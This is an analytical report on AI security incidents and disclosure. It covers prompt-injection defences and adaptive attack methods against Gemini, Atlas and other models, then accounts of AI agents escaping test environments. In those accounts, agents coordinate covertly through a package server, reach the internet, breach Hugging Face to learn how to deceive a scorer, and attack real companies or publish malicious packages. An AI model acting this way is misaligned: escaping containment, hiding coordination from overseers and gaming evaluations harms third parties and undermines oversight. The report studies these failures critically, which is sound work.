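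The post shows that the attacker found a new class of injection and that OpenAI responded with an update, which gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI also says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

But OpenAI does not say how often the attacks worked before and after the update. It calls the process a "rapid response loop" but does not say when it found the new attacks or when it shipped the fix, so readers can't tell how long the repair took. The *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for 9 and 18 December cover changes to blank tabs and conversation titles, among other things, but do not mention a security update. OpenAI may have changed the model on its servers separately from the browser, but users had just as much reason to know about the change.

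The post also gives no results for attacks that OpenAI had not used in training. This is the most serious omission, because an agent trained on thousands of similar injections may have learned to recognise few others.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Google has published much of what OpenAI left out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversarial training of Gemini 2.5 and measures how well it worked.

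The researchers wrote fictional conversations in which Gemini had access to a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contained an injection. An attack succeeded only if Gemini used a tool to send the secret to the attacker, for example by email. The researchers developed the injections on one set of conversations and tested them on another, since a real attacker would not know what the victim had discussed with Gemini.

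Automated attackers produced thousands of successful injections. The researchers paired these with safe responses, in which Gemini ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the defence carried over to a tool not used in training.

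The first test reused injections developed against Gemini 2.0, with 1,799 prompts and five tools that had been left out of the training. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

The researchers then used three automated methods to develop new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) generates many wordings and keeps the most promising. Actor-Critic uses one model to write injections and a second to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make success more likely. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each method found.

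| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 42%, a drop of slightly more than half. Shi and colleagues report this as a reduction of about 47%, which is the difference in percentage points. Results varied widely, though. Gemini 2.5 resisted the random fragments almost completely, but TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool.

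The 18% and the 94.6% are not directly comparable, because the 18% covers many injections and the 94.6% is for the best injection in one scenario. But an attacker would also use the best injection. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the second round of tests they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training either, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The researchers suspect that its greater capability made the natural-language attacks harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions well can also follow an attacker's.

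In the calendar test, a warning helped more than the training did. The researchers added an instruction after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information. Against TAP, the warning cut the success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. On Gemini 2.5, which had both the warning and the training, the success rate was 6.2%. However, a blanket warning is hard to use in a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share private details, such as a passport number with an airline.

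### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Google's two rounds of tests gave such different results because the second used adaptive attackers, which adjust their attacks to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used several kinds of automated search, including reinforcement learning, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

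Some of these defences protect against jailbreaks, but the results were similar for those against prompt injection. One of these is Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses in Copilot to mark outside text. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks against Spotlighting and a similar defence succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that adapted to the defences raised the success rate to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. Separate filters did little better, as the search succeeded over 90% of the time against three of the four tested and 71% of the time against the fourth.

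Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect models against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model as it changed during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the search for attacks covered.

OpenAI's loop seems closer to the approach that worked, because it keeps training the agent against an attacker that also learns. But it may protect poorly against attacks that the automated attacker never tries. On a selection of the tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. This gap is a good reason for OpenAI to keep its bounties and outside testers.

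Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested the defences against a strong attacker, with plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filters' confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not try to measure the cost of breaking it. A filter that a determined specialist can break may still stop someone who copies an old attack from the internet. Attacks can be cheap to develop, though. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

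Fewer studies have tested browser agents this way. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) calls such work limited in scope. Its attacks use pop-ups and landing pages with visible instructions that disguise the attacker's goal. The attacker gets up to ten rounds against each defence and sees the agent's responses or the defence's explanations after each one. This is closer to what an outsider could do to a product like Atlas, because it does not require access to the model's internals.

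### Results in the 2026 system cards

Developers now report some prompt injection results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On OpenAI's own test of injections in outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, apparently compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

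The Atlas post lacked a before-and-after figure like this one. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had produced no training data. It describes no such precaution for its own prompt injection test, so some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

OpenAI also tested Astra with Gray Swan, a security firm whose benchmark can be used to compare developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July, before Astra came out. These results measure the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

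| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On this benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5, and attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against it as against Opus 5. Anthropic chose to publish the chart, in which its own models ranked highest, but the benchmark came from another firm.

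The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is safer evidence of progress than a comparison with older figures, because both models were tested on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark 33.6% of the time within ten attempts. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts, but the two benchmarks may have used different attacks.

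Anthropic has also measured how much its safeguards protect a model that is using a browser. In one test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic would have struggled to learn that the older safeguards added almost nothing if it had tested only the complete product.

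Later browser tests used 129 environments. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, a post on DEV Community, reports that Anthropic had kept these environments out of training, and that an adaptive attacker succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The 31.5% figure does not mean that Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.5, since the tests may have differed in difficulty and in how they counted successes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the browser figure for Opus 5 was zero.

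An agent's resistance to prompt injection also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. A developer that publishes a single figure for prompt injection can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is in its riskiest use.

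### Fewer hijacked agents or less damage

In its December post, OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company hopes to keep lowering the risk by finding new attacks before criminals do and fixing flaws faster.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a similar view two weeks earlier. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares prompt injection with an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model can't reliably separate the two, as EchoLeak showed, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

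David C, a technical director at the NCSC, therefore focuses more on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Like Microsoft, he favours deterministic defences. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Under this rule, the injection could still have fooled the agent in OpenAI's example, but the agent could not have sent the resignation letter, even if nobody had seen that attack before. He also recommends monitoring for failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right.

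Such a rule makes an agent much less useful, since people wanted Atlas to read their email and act on it. David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool for uses where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

When OpenAI launched Atlas, it barred agent mode from downloading files, installing extensions, running code in the browser or using saved passwords. Users could also run the agent without logging in to their accounts, which OpenAI recommended whenever the task allowed. It also advised them to give narrow instructions and to check requests for confirmation carefully.

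Those requests may be a weaker protection than they seem. According to the release notes, ChatGPT is "trained to ask" before many important actions. If the request depends only on the model's training, an injection that hijacks the model may also stop it from asking. OpenAI says sending an email should need confirmation, yet in its example the agent sent the resignation letter. It does not explain whether the agent failed to ask or the demonstration left this step out. A control outside the model would be safer, because the model could not skip it.

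The evidence supports OpenAI's view that the problem will remain. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). That is too uncertain to confirm The Decoder's headline, which suggests that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. Some attacks on the same model also succeeded in Gray Swan's broader test. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is secure.

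There is less evidence for OpenAI's claim about speed. The figures for Astra suggest that repeated adversarial training reduces successful attacks, at least of the kinds that OpenAI tests, but they don't show that a faster loop reduces them further. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish when it found each new class of attack, when it shipped the fix, and how often the attack worked before and after.

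The NCSC's approach would help even with a very good model. If 100,000 agents read a popular webpage containing an injection that works on 0.21% of them, 210 would be hijacked. The harm would then depend on whether those agents can send money or only prepare a payment for the user to approve.

### After Atlas

Atlas lasted less than ten months. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, about 30 days after the planned announcement. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend* noted that Atlas would receive no further security updates.

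According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browsers had proved harder than adding features to the ones they already used. OpenAI did not give prompt injection as the reason for discontinuing Atlas. It moved the agent's browsing abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, offers an extension for Chrome, and has announced a cloud browser for agents.

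The risk of injection carried over to the desktop app, but some of Atlas's limits on the agent may not have. OpenAI lists downloads and account logins among the app's improvements for agents' browser work, whereas the Atlas agent could not download files at launch. BGR adds that the app's browser supports password managers and autofill, though it is unclear whether the agent can use them. If it can, a successful injection could do more damage than in Atlas, and the agent would need to resist attacks better to keep the overall risk the same.

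## The Hugging Face breach: warnings missed, then a public account

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not know about the intrusion until a week after it ended. Staff had seen several warnings beforehand. They patched a weakness in one piece of software and restarted the tests, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Afterwards, OpenAI published a fuller account of its own mistakes than any developer in the cases above.

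The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. An internal research model, never meant for release, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to benchmarks like ExploitGym, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

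### Six weeks of warnings

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had also used it to reach the internet.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
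| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its significance did not reach the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory broke down, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, blocked the known weakness, rebuilt the service and reported the vulnerability to JFrog |

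OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. The responders correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Yet OpenAI writes that when Artifactory broke down a week later, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the message board existed. By then two groups of employees had seen it, a month apart, but neither observation had reached the people who decided whether the tests could restart.

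OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. One possible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack things, so a hacking alert is easy to attribute to the test, especially for someone on call who would have to stop colleagues' work because of it. The late-May observation may have seemed harmless, because a few agents leaving notes for each other doesn't look much like a security incident.

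### Patching the symptom

The repair of 5 and 6 July was competent by the standards of ordinary security work. Within about a day of the alert, staff had removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could make to it. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The agents then found another vulnerability, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

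OpenAI had repaired the software but had not changed the agents. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the message board as a side effect, but it could not undo what the research model had learned while training with the message board and the route to the internet open. OpenAI later found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Sometimes this worked and earned them a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

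A security team can quickly close a route out of a test environment, but it can't stop a model from looking for the next one. The people who trained the model were the ones who could have tried to do that. In terms of the feedback loop, OpenAI had found the flaw but had sent it only to the security team, which was responsible for half the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the July breach mainly as a security issue. OpenAI later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks by methods their developers did not want.

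The retest before 7 July also needed to cover the agents. A useful retest would have given them a task they could not solve and checked whether they tried to leave. After the incident, OpenAI built a roughly similar evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym.

JFrog, by contrast, got prompt reports once OpenAI's security team was involved. OpenAI notified JFrog on 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, and reported further vulnerabilities later that month. The two companies reproduced the problems and checked the patches together, which is how coordinated disclosure is supposed to work. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes.

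But agents had been reaching the internet through a weakness in Artifactory since 26 May, 41 days before that first report, which OpenAI says covered a different vulnerability. If someone had traced the forbidden internet access that the internal team saw in May, JFrog could have started on a patch for its other customers weeks earlier.

### Five days in July

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July, three days after the agents' activity there ended, it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It told users that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still checking whether this affected customers' data. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and informed the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account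 activity.

The notice also describes a problem with other developers' safeguards. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused because the records it needed to submit were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme that gives approved defenders fewer restrictions, but this helped only one company. A smaller victim without the hardware to run a large model would still have lost time during the attack.

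On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had exposed its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual credential use inside OpenAI, where agents had by then begun attacking the company's research systems. Nobody yet had grounds to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its response to the breach, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the affair.

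OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after making the connection. This was very fast compared with the other cases, and OpenAI could easily have defended waiting for a complete investigation. But Hugging Face's users got their first warning from Hugging Face, which published five days earlier because it was willing to do so without knowing who the attacker was.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first post that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the alert on its own network, but a reader could easily think OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The later report shows that the alert came six days after that attack ended, and that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the link. The first post also referred to a "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

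### What the later accounts added

The post of 21 July established who was responsible and roughly what had happened, but did not mention the message board, the June alert or the compromise of 5 July. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete, but gave no date.

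Hugging Face published first, with a technical reconstruction in late July that recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and explained the two flaws that had let them in. For the next week, its account was much more informative than OpenAI's. In updates on 28 and 29 July, OpenAI named Artifactory, disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other services, and said who was helping with the review.

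Two OpenAI employees disclosed the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. They also said the behaviour had begun in May, so outsiders now knew that the agents had been getting round their restrictions for two months. The public learned what OpenAI's staff had known during those months only on 26 August, from the 37-page technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the decision of 27 June and the damage at OpenAI itself, where agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

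In the report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It was slightly harder on itself in the shorter post that accompanied the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote "should" instead of "could". "Should" is more accurate, because responders had the essential facts on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

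### The outside review

Also on 26 August, METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

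The reviewers also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task. Their reasoning showed concern that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained this way, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's post of 26 August adds that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their results.

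The difference affects which fix would work. If the agents had been looking for answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive by keeping the answers off any site they might reach, but that would not have helped here. The technical report nevertheless describes the agents as cheating "by finding the solutions online", so readers who rely on it alone will get the older explanation.

According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the reviewers had used AI agents to help examine the records, because there were too many to read by hand, and that some of the activity had never been recorded. The counts of agents are therefore estimates.

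A more serious limit was that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Every warning in the table above came before 7 July, and OpenAI discovered the breach after the 13th. The reviewers could examine what the agents did during the worst week, but OpenAI is almost the only source for what its employees knew and decided. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which may restrict what it can say in public.

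METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent. That is true of the access it gave, since no outsider in the earlier cases is known to have read the reasoning of a developer's internal models after an incident. A better precedent would also let the reviewers examine the weeks before the incident, when the developer could have prevented it.

### What was still missing

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt, the instructions its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which developers can use as they are or change. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the test environment. If it had, the agents ignored an explicit limit; otherwise, adding one would be an easy improvement. OpenAI did not respond to her question about this.

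She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. The accompanying post partly makes up for this by quoting several messages and pieces of reasoning from July. Leaving out working attack code is defensible, but less so for flaws the vendors had already patched.

The security advisers consulted for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the rest of the industry should adopt. A single company can hardly settle that in a report on its own accident, but OpenAI could have explained the decision of 27 June. Other developers could have learned more from this than from another description of the agents. OpenAI wrote only that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

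### The four-part plan

OpenAI's plan has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The report lists most of the measures under "Changes made" but describes many of them as unfinished.

| Part | In force by 26 August 2026 | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | High-risk code must run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions | Safer versions of shared services such as Artifactory; continuous attacks on the environment by OpenAI's own models |
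| Monitoring | Automated monitors read the reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations; severe alerts page staff at any hour | Monitoring of all work in which a model has tools; automatic shutdown if nobody answers |
| Alignment | A new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure | Wider training to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents |
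| Incident response | After a severe alert, responders should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Rules on what staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may stop or restart a run |

The 30-minute rule most directly addresses what went wrong in June. On-call staff received an alert, understood its cause, and let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to pause the run unless they could show that nothing was wrong. This gives employees needed protection if they stop an expensive experiment and turn out to be mistaken.

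The alignment measures address the half of the problem that the July repair missed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A model that is rewarded only for solving a task has no incentive to give up on an impossible one. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of automated graders that also reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

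OpenAI's evidence that the plan would have worked is weaker than it looks. The company calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. They might do worse against agents that misbehave in new ways. A page is also useful only if someone acts on it, and when a monitoring tool alerted staff two weeks before the breach, they let the test continue.

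The figures for OpenAI's public products have a similar gap. The company found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses, but does not give the rates before and after. If half of the agents misbehaved without these controls, one in 200 would still misbehave after a hundredfold drop. That would be six agents out of 1,200, and in July it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and pass them to the rest.

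OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs. Neither review is the same as having an outside team attack the rebuilt environment before the tests resume, as the British government's testers did with OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the report, the plan was tested when an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The most detailed description comes from a lawsuit that California filed in November, whose claims no court has tested. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

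If that is right, the four parts of the plan had mixed results. Containment failed even after the hardening, and so did alignment, at least for this agent, which had again gone outside its limits. Monitoring was far better than in July, when agents were on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover them. Incident response fell short of OpenAI's own standard, under which staff should pause the work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes of being paged. It is unclear, though, whether this alert was severe enough for that rule to apply, or when anyone was paged.

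Two hours is a long time for software that works this fast. METR found that, in July, hundreds of agents were using a new way into Hugging Face within hours of one agent discovering it. Two hours is still much shorter than the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face, and the September agent is not known to have broken into anything. OpenAI wrote in August that it was working on automatic shutdown for evaluations when staff do not respond, and that fully automatic shutdown for severe problems was a long-term aim. The September run suggests that automatic shutdown should have been in place before the tests resumed.

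OpenAI then paused work on its most advanced model until it could fix the problem. It had already paused some training in August while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, harshly criticises the negligence that led to the Hugging Face breach but credits the company for pausing, responding faster and taking incidents seriously. He is less impressed by its communication, as OpenAI included the September escape in a Friday-afternoon announcement about other matters, where readers could easily miss it.

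OpenAI's decision to pause is more encouraging than the escape is worrying. In early July, the company restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service. In September, it stopped its most advanced work after a less damaging event. Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that on 28 September the company also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. A pause gives engineers time but does not itself repair anything. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI changed before it resumed work, and whether it repeated the conditions of the escape to test those changes.

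Some former staff doubt that procedures will be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that the companies need a different culture as well as better rules. thezvi quotes his statement and agrees with him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The events of June give this view some support. The monitoring tool worked and the responders found the cause, but they did not treat agents taking over part of the network as a reason to stop. A 30-minute rule will help with the next alert of that kind, but not if an employee notices something odd, as the team did in May, and no monitor raises an alert.

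### The legal cost of a public account

OpenAI's disclosures also had legal consequences. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena the week the technical report came out. California issued one in October and sued on 16 November.

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. It claims the company tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove. The complaint covers matters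 well beyond Hugging Face, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri called the company's efforts to understand the problem "extensive and transparent", in a statement reported by Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests. These disclosures make OpenAI's experience less unusual, but they do not explain why its staff let the June test continue.

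Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspected that some companies already avoid acknowledging jailbreak reports for fear of lawsuits, and a 37-page account of missed warnings would give a prosecutor much more evidence than an unanswered email. But silence would not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to the police and found an OpenAI server name in its evidence.

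California also objects to what OpenAI did not publish. According to the complaint, by the time of the suit OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all were successful attacks, and some may have affected nobody outside the company. If the figures are right, the public still knew of only about a third of the incidents four months after the breach.

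European rules on reporting AI incidents might not have required even the main disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules may not cover the research model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI never put it on the market. A rule that applies only to released models would not cover the stage at which OpenAI tests its most capable systems with some safeguards switched off.

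## Model intrusions during tests: when those affected were told

Hugging Face detected the agents in its systems without OpenAI's help. Several other organisations that AI models broke into during tests in 2026 didn't notice the intrusion, so they could learn of it only from whoever had run or reviewed the test. How soon they heard depended on when somebody looked through the old test records and how long the developer then waited to write to them.

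### Five disclosures

These five cases became public between July and September 2026. In one of them, the test that went wrong was AISI's own.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two; third not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| AISI: its own test runs | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | AISI |
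| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Meta |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press, after which Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |

Anthropic published six days after finding its three incidents, and AISI published a week after its last test run. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion at least six weeks before the Australian public learned of it. Google confirmed its incident about four months after its test. Too many dates are unknown to rank all five fairly, and the most important missing date is when the victims were notified.

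The causes differed too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's three incidents, nobody had meant the models to have internet access.

Two of the discoveries followed directly from OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing its own tests after the breach. Anthropic began searching its records two days after the announcement and gives OpenAI's disclosure as its reason. This is much better evidence for Venables's argument for publishing than his own Vertex AI example.

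Developers can also share a flaw because they hire the same tester. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, which designs and runs security tests for AI developers. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI post about another Irregular exercise, in which a target's invented name matched a real web address and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. One of Anthropic's incidents started with the same coincidence. A shared testing company can act partly as a coordinator, because it knows which other clients have used the faulty exercise.

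### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found suspicious records on the first day, 23 July, and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

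- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its invented target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it did not stop in any of them.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for code written in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
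- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

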